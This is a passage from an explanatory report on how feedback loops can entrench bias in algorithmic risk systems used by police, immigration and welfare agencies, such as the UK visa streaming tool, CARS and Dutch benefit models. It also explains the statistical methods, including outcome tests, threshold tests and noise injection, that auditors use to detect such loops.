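Other automated systems that flag people as suspicious have also spread. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme that scans records from licence-plate readers and flags drivers whose travel patterns look suspicious. Border Patrol or police have stopped cars based on such scans in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin. Teams at the Department of Homeland Security also flag people for stops and searches based on their financial activity. Immigration officers use ELITE, a tool built by Palantir that maps possible targets for deportation and scores how likely they are to be at an address. One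 officer testified that a lead from ELITE had led to a raid, but did not know what data the tool's recommendations were based on.

These systems could create selective labels. If officers search only flagged drivers, any drugs they find will seem to confirm that the travel pattern was suspicious, while drugs in other cars will go unrecorded. Laperruque does not report whether the results of stops go back into the software. In several cases, the real reason for a stop emerged only through the driver's inquiries or in court. If officers record a minor traffic offence as the reason, researchers won't be able to tell stops prompted by the software from ordinary ones.

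*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a British study that brought together 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to judge 13 uses of AI. Every group that rated hot-spot mapping called it a medium risk that needed rigorous checks, and every group that rated the risk profiling of individuals called it unacceptable. Jorgensen and colleagues add that police rarely carry out or publish evaluations of how such tools affect racial groups.

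### A trial that could detect a cumulative loop

A suitable trial would assign whole police districts to different methods for at least a year. Some districts would use software that retrains on new records, and others would use the same software without retraining, as in Weng and colleagues' comparison using simulated restaurant recommendations. Police in a third set of districts would patrol without forecasts, to show how the racial gap changes without them. Each district's software would have to learn only from that district's records, or one method could affect the results of another.

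The researchers would also need a measure of crime that does not depend on patrols, such as repeated victim surveys or hospital injury records. Software that never retrains gradually goes out of date, so a difference in patrols would mean little unless the researchers could compare it with where crime was actually happening. The police would need to record stops as well as arrests, and to mark each crime as discovered by officers or reported by the public.

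Location data could show where officers actually went. In *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) used anonymised phone data to track nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large American cities. Officers spent 0.36 percent more time in a neighbourhood for each additional percentage point of Black residents, and a disparity remained after the researchers accounted for crime-driven demand for policing. A trial could take the same measurement every month. If the loop amplifies the disparity, the gap should grow faster in the districts where the software is retrained than in those where it is not.

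A trial in one city would probably have too few districts to be convincing. Pittsburgh has six police zones, so there are only 20 ways to choose three of them for retraining. Even if the disparity grew more in all three retrained zones than in any of the others, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. The trial would therefore need several cities to run the same software under the same rules.

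## Investigations of visa and welfare systems

Governments also use software to decide which visa applicants and benefit claimants to check most closely. Most of the evidence about these systems comes from inspectors, auditors, journalists and lawsuits. It rarely includes a comparison group, but reading a system's rules or training data can sometimes reveal whether its past results affect its later decisions.

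### The British visa streaming tool

In 2015 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, began sorting visa applications with a program called the streaming tool. It used a series of yes-or-no questions to rate each application green (low risk), amber or red. Bolt (2017) reported in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* that managers told inspectors they supplied the tool with data on known immigration abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions.

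The Home Office also kept a list of suspect nationalities. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), anyone with a listed nationality automatically got a red rating. Other nationalities could contribute to a red or amber rating when combined with other facts.

The table shows how officials in Croydon, south London, dealt with applications for visit visas in January and February 2017:

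| Rating | Applications | Refused | Decisions expected per official per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.6% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.9% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.4% | 25 |

Applications rated red made up 27 percent of the total and 74 percent of the refusals. A tool that correctly identified weak applications would produce the same pattern, so these figures do not show that the ratings caused refusals. For settlement visas, officials refused 37.5 percent of amber applications and 28 percent of red ones in the same two months.

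Other evidence also suggested that the ratings influenced officials. The daily targets allowed about six minutes for a green application and seventeen for a red one. Managers had to review refusals of green applications and approvals of red ones, but they did not have to review decisions that matched the rating, except in general quality checks. Officials therefore had less to explain when their decisions matched the rating. Managers also appeared to use the rating to justify some decisions that inspectors disputed.

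Bolt warned that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool" and that officials might look for evidence to support a rating and overlook evidence against it. Campaigners later cited the first warning as a finding that this had already happened, although the inspection had identified it only as a risk.

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and rights. They alleged a feedback loop:

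1. A nationality is on the suspect list, so its applicants get red ratings.
2. Officials examine those applications more sceptically and refuse more of them.
3. The Home Office counts the refusals as "adverse events" against the nationality.
4. The adverse events help keep the nationality on the list.

The charity argued that this made the tool irrational as well as racially discriminatory, according to its barristers' account, Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). UK Human Rights Blog traces the third step, which closes the loop, to the ministerial authorisation that allowed officials to treat nationalities differently and counted a refused visa as an adverse event. Bolt also found that staff regularly updated the tool with feedback from the officials who made the decisions. But neither source gives figures that would show whether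 a nationality stayed on the list only because of its refusals.

The challenge got the tool withdrawn, but no court ruled on the claim or tested the evidence for a loop. Government lawyers wrote in August 2020 that the Home Office would suspend the tool from 7 August while it redesigned the process. *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020) quotes their statement that the redesign "does not mean that the [home secretary] accepts the allegations". The lawyers said it was a convenient time for the change because the pandemic had reduced applications. The barristers called the challenge successful, and Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* described it as the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm.

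### The system that replaced it

The first replacement ignored nationality. According to Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, staff checked whether applicants met at least three of four conditions:

- they had travelled to the UK or Ireland, or lived in one of a group of European countries, in the past five years
- the trip would cost them no more than a tenth of their annual income
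- they or their sponsor had worked for the past two years
- they would stay for less than a month

Applicants who met three conditions went to a junior official, and the rest went to a more senior one.

Even without nationality as a factor, the first condition could create a feature loop, because someone who is refused a UK visa by the Home Office cannot build up a record of visits to the UK. A refused borrower's credit history stays empty in the same way. The loop would be weaker for people who could go to Ireland or elsewhere in Europe, because time there would also count.

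The Home Office resumed using nationality in October 2021. The following month it introduced a partly automated program, later called the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), which rates visa applications as complex or non-complex. CARS compares each application with risk profiles, which are combinations of characteristics that the Home Office associates with abuse. A profile can use nationality only if the nationality is on a list approved by a minister.

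Neal reports that a nationality can qualify for this list through the number of its citizens who have claimed asylum in the UK, or through its rate of refusals for deception, such as using forged documents. Home Office managers said they refreshed the list twice a year, so officials' past refusals for deception can affect which nationalities they may examine more closely in future. This loop is narrower than the one alleged in 2020, because refusals for other reasons, such as too little money for the trip, do not count.

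Closer examination can uncover more deception. In one week, staff in Croydon found 80 to 100 forgeries in applications that CARS had sent for additional checks, notably more than the number of suspected forgeries before CARS. Suppose that 3 percent of applications from each of two nationalities contain forged documents, and that only one nationality is on the list. If officials catch 60 percent of the forgeries from the listed nationality and 20 percent from the other, they record deception rates of 1.8 and 0.6 percent. With a threshold of 1 percent, the first nationality would stay on the list at every refresh and the second would stay off it. (The real criteria use the volume of refusals and a global average.) The false difference would persist, but it would grow only if officials kept increasing the checks.

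Asylum claims could have the opposite effect. If closer scrutiny cuts the number of visas for a nationality from 8,000 to 6,000, and 2 percent of visa holders claim asylum, the number of claims falls from 160 to 120. The nationality then looks safer in a count of claims, although the rate per visa has not changed. Knowing the rules is not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits)* (2023) states that CARS uses only basic algorithms, not machine learning. A loop can still form, because officials who revise a list using new refusals do by hand what retraining does automatically. The guidance also requires statistical evidence for every risk profile and forbids officials from using the rating as a basis for their decision.

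Inspectors also saw staff create a feedback loop themselves. At one office, staff noticed that junior officials often reclassified applications from certain overseas application centres as complex. Staff then began ignoring CARS when it rated applications from those centres as non-complex, and sent them straight to senior officials. Earlier decisions about some applicants had become a reason to treat later applicants from the same place differently. Because junior officials no longer saw these applications, they could not report if they had become simpler. Neal noted that the practice was inconsistent with Home Office policy.

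The best-documented harm from a complex rating is delay. Of the applications received on 1 November 2022, 48 percent of those rated complex took more than 15 working days, compared with 7 percent of those rated non-complex. It is less clear whether the rating also affects refusals. Inspectors read 100 case files and found no sign in 81 that the rating had influenced the decision. In the other 19, officials had written that they took the rating into account, a phrase they described as standard wording. But officials may not notice or record the rating's influence, so their notes are weak evidence that it had none.

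*An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026) found the same kinds of data in use more recently, with the risk profiles relying mainly on asylum claims by people who had been given visas and on refusals for false statements or documents. Between January 2024 and June 2025, CARS rated 896,185 visit visa applications, 21 percent of the total, as complex. There were more than 200 risk profiles for visit visas by mid-2025, up from 41 that routed applications as complex at the end of 2022. A feedback loop could explain the increase, but the Home Office had also set up a risk team in 2023 to reduce asylum claims by visa holders, and some profiles may have become more specific.

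A complex rating does not always lead to more checks. Among 29,402 student applications rated complex, 43 percent had no interview or additional check, and officials refused 23 percent.

The profiles also leave out overstaying, because the Home Office considers its data on departures too unreliable. Accurate departure records would cover everyone who entered on a visa, whatever officials had suspected about them. These records would still be selective labels, since nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have left on time.

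### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits in advance and can demand the money back if it later decides that a parent was not entitled to them. In 2013 it began using a risk classification model to choose applications for review. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) explained that the model gave each application a risk score, and that officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones with no information about why the scores were high.

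The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In an investigation published in 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used this input from March 2016 to October 2018, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had also kept records of second nationalities that it should have deleted, and used nationality in searches for organised fraud. In one case described by Amnesty, a report about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led officials to look into about 6,000 Ghanaian applicants.

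In a review, officials often treated a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution as grounds to reclaim the whole benefit, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month.

The model learned from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. An official who examined a non-Dutch parent's file more strictly could find a paperwork mistake that would have gone unnoticed in another file, and training on that result would then lead the model to score such parents as riskier. Amnesty argued that a self-learning model could reinforce discrimination in this way. The official findings establish that the tax authority discriminated, but not how much of the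 difference in scores came from the model's earlier selections, or whether the difference grew.

The tax authority also kept a separate blacklist of possible fraudsters, known as FSV, which named about 270,000 people, many of whom did not know they were on it. Officials could check a listed person's later tax returns more closely or refuse them a repayment plan. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority over the list in 2022. The blacklist shows how a past suspicion could affect a person's later treatment without any model, although a full feedback loop would also require the closer checks to produce new entries.

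### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model between 2017 and 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. People with high scores could face an investigation into their finances and private lives, and could lose their benefits. The city's Court of Audit warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city suspended it.

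The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *Wired* obtained the model and its training data, and published their analysis in 2023 as *Inside the Suspicion Machine*. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective comments. The journalists varied these characteristics to see how the scores changed. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score.

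The training data came from 12,707 past investigations. Their outcomes were selective labels, and they did not separate fraud from honest mistakes.

The way a city chooses people to investigate can mislead such a model. Investigating one group more often would not by itself do so, because the model learns from the rate of problems found in each group, not the total. Suppose 10 percent of women and 10 percent of men have broken a rule. The city investigates 1,000 men at random and finds 100 problems. It investigates 200 women, all after tip-offs that are right 30 percent of the time, and finds 60. A model trained without data on the tip-offs will rate women as three times as risky as men.

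Retraining the model on the results of investigations it prompted could then reduce the error. If investigators used the model to select another 1,000 women, about whom nobody had complained, they would find about 100 problems, and the recorded rate for women would fall from 30 to 13 percent. But if investigators trusted the model and treated small mistakes by those women as violations, the rate could stay high. The published analysis shows that the model learned from past investigations. It does not establish which outcome would have occurred, or whether later versions were trained on investigations the model had prompted.

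### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that needed further investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) followed the project for *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The city used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and past benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. It chose a type of model whose scores officials could explain. It also consulted outside experts and a council representing welfare recipients, but the council opposed the project.

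The first version still wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. It had learned from about 3,400 past investigations, and characteristics that seem neutral can be linked to nationality. The developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less. In their tests, this largely removed the difference.

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding applications with real problems. One possible reason is that people investigated in the past differed from the new applicants, so a correction that worked on the old data did not work on the new applications. The city ended the project in November 2023 because the model had met neither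 of its main aims, fairer treatment and better-targeted investigations.

Smart Check did not form a feedback loop because the city ended the pilot before retraining the system on cases it had selected. But the pilot showed that a developer can correct a known bias in data from past investigations and still get a different bias with new applicants.

### How strong the evidence for each loop is

The table grades only the evidence for the return path, the use of past outcomes in later decisions. "Documented" means an investigator found this use in the rules or saw it in practice, "inferred" means the system's known design makes it likely, and "alleged" means the claim comes mainly from one side of a dispute.

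| Case | Grade | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| British streaming tool | Alleged | Whether refusals kept any nationality on the list |
| CARS nationality list | Documented | Whether additional checks changed which nationalities qualified |
| Staff overriding CARS for certain overseas centres | Documented | Whether the applicants' chances of a visa changed |
| Dutch childcare benefits model | Inferred | How far the model's own selections shaped its later scores |
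| Rotterdam welfare model | Inferred | Whether investigations it prompted entered later training data |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | None operated | What retraining would have done |

None of these investigations measured the same disparity over successive rounds, so even the documented cases do not show that feedback amplified it. In the CARS cases, results fed back into later decisions through a list that ministers approved and a habit that staff had developed. An auditor who examined only the software would have missed both.

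The cases also cannot show how common such loops are, because investigators tend to examine systems that people have already complained about. Suppose a government uses 200 systems, of which 20 contain a loop, and journalists examine ten that have attracted complaints. If they find loops in six, the rate among the published cases will be 60 percent, while the rate among all the systems is 10 percent. Adding more cases chosen in the same way would not correct this bias.

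Secrecy can hide other loops. British officials routinely cite national security when they withhold or heavily redact information about AI in the immigration system, according to *New report*, an October 2026 press release from the campaign group Open Rights Group. The Home Office has argued that "unscrupulous parties" could exploit more openness about the streaming tool. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration accepted that risk but still called for more transparency. To estimate how common loops are, researchers would need a complete list of the systems in use and access to a random sample of them, including those that nobody has complained about.

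## Why the loops are hard to detect

Full access to a system is often not enough to find a loop, because part of the loop may run through people, other organisations or other software. The figures auditors usually check can also look normal, or even improve, while the loop is running.

### Direct and hidden loops

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), engineers at Google warned that machine-learning systems build up large maintenance costs, partly because of feedback loops. They call a loop direct when a model influences the selection of its own future training data, as a lender's model can. Direct loops are hard to analyse, but the lender at least has both the model's decisions and the training data that results from them.

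In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. For example, one program may choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. Changing the reviews changes which products people click on, and the product program learns from those clicks. Its new choices then affect which reviews people read. The systems may even belong to different companies. An error in one investment firm's model can change its trades and move the prices that another firm's model learns from. Neither firm could find the loop in its own code.

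Sculley and colleagues warn about "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its makers' knowledge. A company might write its model's daily predictions to a file, and another team might feed them into its own model. If the second model's decisions affect the data the first model uses, they create an unintended feedback loop.

### From a suspicion to a record

Many steps can separate a category from its effect. At a hypothetical benefits agency that helps tenants with their rent, staff believe that newcomers to the country break the rules more often than long-time residents.

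The software that selects files for inspection might use the length of time at the current address, which is short for most newcomers, instead of nationality or country of birth. Someone who searched the code for either of those would find nothing.

An inspector opens a file with a high score, reads it more closely than usual and finds a small gift the tenant did not declare. The database records a violation and the inspector's name but not the score, so the result looks like an independent human judgement.

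The agency reports the violation to the tax office, which marks the tenant as unreliable. The agency later uses these marks to improve its own scores. Its staff think of the marks as outside evidence, and neither organisation holds the records that would show where the suspicion began.

Some effects take months to appear. A tenant who loses the benefit in January may fall behind on the rent, lose the flat in September and miss a letter from the agency in October. The missed letter counts as a new violation. By then the agency may have changed its software twice, and nobody connects the letter with the January decision. Sculley and colleagues note that loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, which may happen if the owner seldom updates the model.

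Several models can also form a loop together. For example, a fraud model gives a tenant a high score, and a scheduling model puts high-scoring files at the back of the queue. The tenant's payment then arrives late, which leaves the tenant in debt. A third model predicts who will fall into debt, and the fraud model uses those predictions. Each team could test its own model and find that it works as intended.

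*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) describes a search engine that promotes pages it classifies as news. Promotion brings more clicks, which the classifier treats as a sign that a page is news. If engineers knew that this was the only feedback route, they could switch off promotion in a small experiment and measure the difference. In large systems where many classifiers feed into one another, they cannot list all the routes in advance.

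### What a model learns from inspections

Suppose the agency supports 10,000 newcomers and 10,000 long-time residents, and 5 percent of each group have broken a rule. Inspectors check 20 percent of the newcomers and 5 percent of the long-time residents. They choose people at random within each group and catch every violation in the files they open.

| | Newcomers | Long-time residents |
|---|---|---|
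| People who have broken a rule | 500 | 500 |
| People inspected | 2,000 | 500 |
| Recorded violations | 100 | 25 |
| Recorded violations as a share of the group | 1% | 0.25% |
| Recorded violations as a share of inspections | 5% | 5% |

A model that counts everyone without a recorded violation as clean learns that newcomers are four times as risky, while a model trained only on inspected people shows no difference. Which model gets built may depend on whether the database fills the violation field with "no" or leaves it blank until someone inspects the file.

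As at the factory, the false difference persists if the agency divides next year's 2,500 inspections in proportion to predicted risk, and grows if it inspects only the people with the highest scores.

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, studied the general problem using police searches. In their model, an officer searches a person if

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR.

The left side is the officer's estimate of the chance that the person is carrying something illegal (Y = 1). The officer bases it on recorded facts (X), unrecorded impressions (U), and race (R, which is 1 for African Americans and 0 for white people). The cost of a search is c, and τ measures the officer's prejudice. The larger τ is, the less suspicion the officer needs to search an African American.

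Rambachan and Roth prove that the effect of this prejudice on a model depends on what the model learns to predict. As τ rises, African Americans' predicted risk rises or stays the same if the model learns to predict whom officers will search, or if it learns from everyone and treats unsearched people as clean. But if it learns only from the results of searches, their predicted risk falls or stays the same, which Rambachan and Roth call "bias reversal".

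Bias reversal could happen at the agency if inspectors stopped choosing at random. Suppose each group has 10,000 people. In each group, 1,000 people give confused answers at an interview, and 320 of them have broken a rule, as have 180 of the other 9,000. Nobody records the confused answers. Inspectors check only the confused long-time residents and find 320 violations in 1,000 files. Because they distrust newcomers, they check the 1,000 confused ones and 1,000 others, and find 340 violations in 2,000 files. A model trained only on these inspections would put the risk at 32 percent for long-time residents and 17 percent for newcomers.

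Rambachan and Roth found the same pattern in a simulation using records of New York police searches from 2008 to 2013. They varied the bias in the data by treating some searches as if they had never happened. When the data were more biased against African Americans, the model trained on search results placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the other two kinds of model placed more.

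The simulation trains each model only once, so it contains no feedback loop. It also assumes that officers honestly record what they find, which rules out planted or ignored evidence. But the result means that an auditor who knows only that past inspections were biased cannot tell in which direction the model will err.

### When hit rates mislead

The hit rate, the share of inspections that find a violation, is 5 percent for both groups in the table. Because the inspectors chose files at random within each group and checked them all equally well, the equal rates show that newcomers break the rules no more often, so there is no good reason to inspect them four times as often.

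When officials pick people who seem suspicious, as they usually do, economists interpret hit rates differently. If officials require less evidence to inspect one group, they will inspect more innocent people in that group, and its hit rate should be lower. Equal hit rates therefore count as evidence of equal treatment. The agency would pass this test, which is known as the outcome test.

The outcome test can also find bias where there is none. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which white drivers have either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying something illegal, and Black drivers have either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. Police can easily tell the types apart, and they search anyone of either race whose chance is at least 10 percent. Searches of white drivers succeed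 75 percent of the time and searches of Black drivers only 50 percent, so the test wrongly indicates bias against Black drivers. The test fails because it compares average success rates, when bias would be a difference in the minimum chance at which police search drivers of each race.

Simoiu and colleagues developed a "threshold test" that tries to estimate this minimum level of suspicion from the search and hit rates of many police departments. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local departments in North Carolina:

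| | Black drivers | White drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 departments: share searched | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| All 100 departments: hit rate | 29% | 32% |
| All 100 departments: estimated threshold | 7% | 15% |
| Raleigh: share searched | 4% | 2% |
| Raleigh: hit rate | 16% | 13% |
| Raleigh: estimated threshold | 6% | 9% |

Across the 100 departments, the hit rates for white and Black drivers differ by only 3 percentage points, although the estimated threshold for searching white drivers is about twice as high. In Raleigh, the hit rates suggest that police were biased against white drivers, while the thresholds suggest bias against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think that officers in Raleigh could more easily tell which Black drivers were carrying something illegal, perhaps because it was more often in plain view.

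The threshold test also depends on assumptions. Different thresholds can produce the same search and hit rates if the spread of suspicion within each group also differs. To choose between the possibilities, Simoiu and colleagues assume that the spread follows a particular family of curves and varies across departments in a regular way. They acknowledge that nobody can know for sure which test is right about Raleigh.

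In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) offer a simpler check that compares both the rate of decisions and their success across groups. They prove that, under a common statistical assumption, at least one comparison must be correct, so a finding is reliable when both agree. In North Carolina, both comparisons indicated bias against Black drivers in 57 police departments, but they conflicted in 42.

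Even a reliable finding of bias says nothing about a loop, because officials may have treated people the same way before the software arrived.

### Accuracy that the loop produces

Suppose the agency uses the model that counts uninspected people as compliant, and divides its inspections in proportion to the predicted risks. The model predicts recorded violations for 1 percent of newcomers and 0.25 percent of long-time residents. A year later, the records match these predictions exactly. The agency could reasonably conclude that the model is excellent, even though newcomers and long-time residents are equally likely to break the rules.

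A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, would also mislead the agency. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who has the outcome than to a random person who does not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The agency's model has an AUC of 0.65 when tested against the recorded violations, but only 0.5 when tested against the real ones.

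Medicine has a more dangerous version of this problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will live at least six months, and treats only the patients predicted to do so. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But these tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

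For example, suppose that 60 percent of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while patients with fast-growing tumours have a survival rate of 40 percent with it and 20 percent without it. If a hospital that treated everyone stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more in every 100 of them die within six months. If the two groups are the same size, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the wider gap in survival makes the outcomes easier to predict.

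A hospital might notice the problem by checking the model's calibration, meaning how closely its predicted percentages match what happens. The model predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20 percent did. However, if the hospital retrains the model on the new data, the model will predict 20 percent and look well calibrated again.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their set-up, a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it leaves treatment unchanged or changes it where treatment has no effect. We should therefore expect a useful model to make some of its predictions wrong by changing outcomes, so poor calibration after deployment is not necessarily a bad sign.

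For the same reason, a model's AUC can fall when the model is helping patients. Suppose a model helps doctors identify people with a 20 percent risk of a heart attack, and medication cuts that risk to 12 percent. Doctors don't treat the other people, who have a 10 percent risk. If the two groups are the same size, the AUC falls from 0.60 to 0.53. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might then withdraw a model that was preventing heart attacks.

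Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that one can tell from the change in AUC whether a model helped or harmed patients, if one also knows whom the hospital treated before and after deploying it. Their rule applies to a simple case, in which the model uses a single yes-or-no fact about each patient and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. They study only one deployment, without retraining.

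### Deleting the protected attribute

Suppose the agency responds to complaints by deleting the field that identifies newcomers, and the software uses the tenant's district instead. Eight in ten newcomers live in the north of the city, and eight in ten long-time residents live in the south. The software still counts uninspected people as clean.

The north therefore has 85 of the old recorded violations and the south has 40. Dividing 2,500 inspections in the same proportion gives 1,700 to the north and 800 to the south. If inspectors choose at random within each district, they now check 15.2 percent of newcomers and 9.8 percent of long-time residents. The gap is much smaller than before, but it will not shrink further, because the violation rate is the same everywhere and next year's inspections will again find 85 violations in the north and 40 in the south.

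The deletion also makes the remaining gap harder to measure, because the agency no longer records who is a newcomer. If the software combined several clues, such as district, length of tenancy and type of job, it might identify newcomers almost perfectly and restore most of the original gap.

An auditor who recovered the missing information could still overlook the gap. Inspectors check 17 percent of people in the north and 8 percent in the south, whichever group they belong to, so an analysis that compares newcomers only with long-time residents of the same district will find no difference. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) makes this point about redlining, in which lenders discriminate by refusing loans in particular neighbourhoods. An analysis that controls for neighbourhood hides this discrimination.

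Leaving district out of the analysis can be a mistake too. If people in the north really did break the rules more often, some of the difference in inspections would be justified. To decide whether to control for district, the auditor needs to know the true violation rates, but the loop has distorted the records of them.

Deleting the attribute can even prevent a useful correction. Rambachan and Roth point out that allowing a model to use race may sometimes reduce discrimination. In the first version of the example, an agency that knows who is a newcomer can correct for the number of inspections in each group.

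### Why one fairness test is not enough

The fourfold difference in inspections could have grown from equal treatment. Suppose the agency began by inspecting 1,250 people in each group, and by chance a few more newcomers than long-time residents ended up on record in the first year. In response, managers moved 75 inspections from long-time residents to newcomers each year. After ten years, they were inspecting 2,000 newcomers and 500 long-time residents.

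A fairness test before the first change would have shown no difference between the two groups. A year later, inspectors would have been checking 13 percent more newcomers than long-time residents and finding about 66 violations among newcomers and 59 among long-time residents, a gap that chance could easily produce. If auditors compared each year only with the previous one, they would see the share of newcomers inspected rise by 0.75 percentage points each time. If they compared hit rates, they would find about 5 percent for both groups in all ten years.

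A gap can also appear to shrink because people leave. If half of the newcomers stopped claiming because they found the inspections humiliating, inspecting 20 percent of the rest would mean 1,000 inspections instead of 2,000. The gap in total inspections would fall by two-thirds, although newcomers who still claimed would be just as likely to be inspected as before. Pagan and colleagues note that departing users can also make the loop in speech recognition hard to detect.

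Correcting a model once may not solve the problem. Pagan and colleagues report that methods for making models fairer often work in the short term but less well after many rounds of decisions, because their designers assume that the population will stay the same. Fybish and Susnjak warn that models trained to avoid bias can become biased after deployment, even when their owners have policies to prevent it.

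### Disparities that a loop did not cause

People who expect a feedback loop can also see one where there is none. Suppose the agency introduces a new form for declaring income and prints it only in the national language. Over three years, the share of newcomers who break a rule, mostly by mistake, rises from 5 to 8 percent. The software learns from the inspection results and sends more inspectors to newcomers, and the inspectors record still more violations. An auditor who plotted the scores, inspections and recorded violations would see all three rise together, just as they might in a runaway loop.

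The rise in the hit rate to 8 percent is a clue here, because the rate would have stayed at 5 percent if only the number of inspections had changed. But inspections can also change people's behaviour. If the inspections delayed payments and drove tenants to take undeclared work, the loop itself would raise the hit rate.

A wrong diagnosis can leave the real cause in place. The agency might switch off the software when it should have translated the form. It might also dismiss the rise as a product of biased inspections, and thousands of newcomers would keep making a mistake that could make them lose their benefit.

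Trends and chance can also look like feedback. Wager and colleagues point out that today's and tomorrow's predictions are almost always strongly correlated, whether or not one affects the other. Both may follow a trend or reflect something that changes slowly, such as poverty. Unusual values also tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. If a district that normally has 20 violations a year happens to have 30, the agency may send extra inspectors, and the count will probably fall the next year even if the inspections have no effect. Managers might conclude that the inspections had deterred people, and a researcher might conclude that the loop was correcting itself.

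Comparing the figures before and after a system's launch does not solve this problem. As van Amsterdam and colleagues note, other policies may change at the same time, and outcomes may already have been improving or getting worse. If the agency launched its software in the same month as the new form, no analysis of the overall totals could separate their effects. To do that, an investigator needs some decisions to differ for reasons unrelated to the people concerned, such as small random changes added to the predictions.

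## Audits that use randomness

A feedback loop is causal, so an auditor testing for one needs some decisions that the system did not make. If a benefits agency randomly selects people for closer review, those it reviews and those it doesn't will be alike on average, and any later difference too large to be chance must come from the review.

### Adding noise to live predictions

Noise injection applies this idea to a model's scores. Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference between a model's next prediction and the one it would have made if nobody had seen its last prediction. Nobody can observe the second quantity, and switching the model off to find out may break other software that depends on it. They therefore make small random changes to the predictions instead:

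1. The auditor calculates each person's score as usual and draws a small random number, ν, for that person.
2. Officials and other software receive only the sum of the two. The auditor keeps a record of ν.
3. In the next period, the auditor calculates everyone's score again.
4. The auditor estimates the strength of the feedback, β, as

β = Cov(next score, ν) / Var(ν).

The covariance measures how much the next scores rise and fall with the noise ν, and the variance measures how spread out the noise was. Because ν was drawn at random, it can be related to the next score only by chance or because someone or something reacted to the published score.

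Suppose the agency scores 20,000 tenants from 0 to 100, and a separate coin toss for each tenant adds 2 points to the score or subtracts 2. A year later, the tenants who got the extra points score 41.2 on average and the others 40.0. The covariance between the adjustment and the later score is 1.2, and the variance of the adjustment is 4, so β is 0.3. Each additional point this year leads to another 0.3 points next year. The auditor doesn't need to know whether this happens through closer inspections or some other route.

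The standard error of the estimate is roughly

SD(next score) / [SD(ν) · √n],

where SD is the standard deviation and n the number of people. If next year's scores have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is 0.07, and the 95 percent confidence interval for β runs from 0.16 to 0.44. Doubling the noise would halve the standard error, as would quadrupling the number of tenants. Wager and colleagues also found a cheaper improvement. This year's score is usually a good guide to next year's, so the auditor can first subtract the score that each tenant would be expected to get. If that leaves a standard deviation of 8, the interval narrows to between 0.24 and 0.36.

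### Comparing groups

An average estimate of feedback can hide a loop that affects one group more than another. Wager and colleagues suggest estimating feedback separately for different regions, and the same calculation works for social groups if the auditor knows who belongs to each one.

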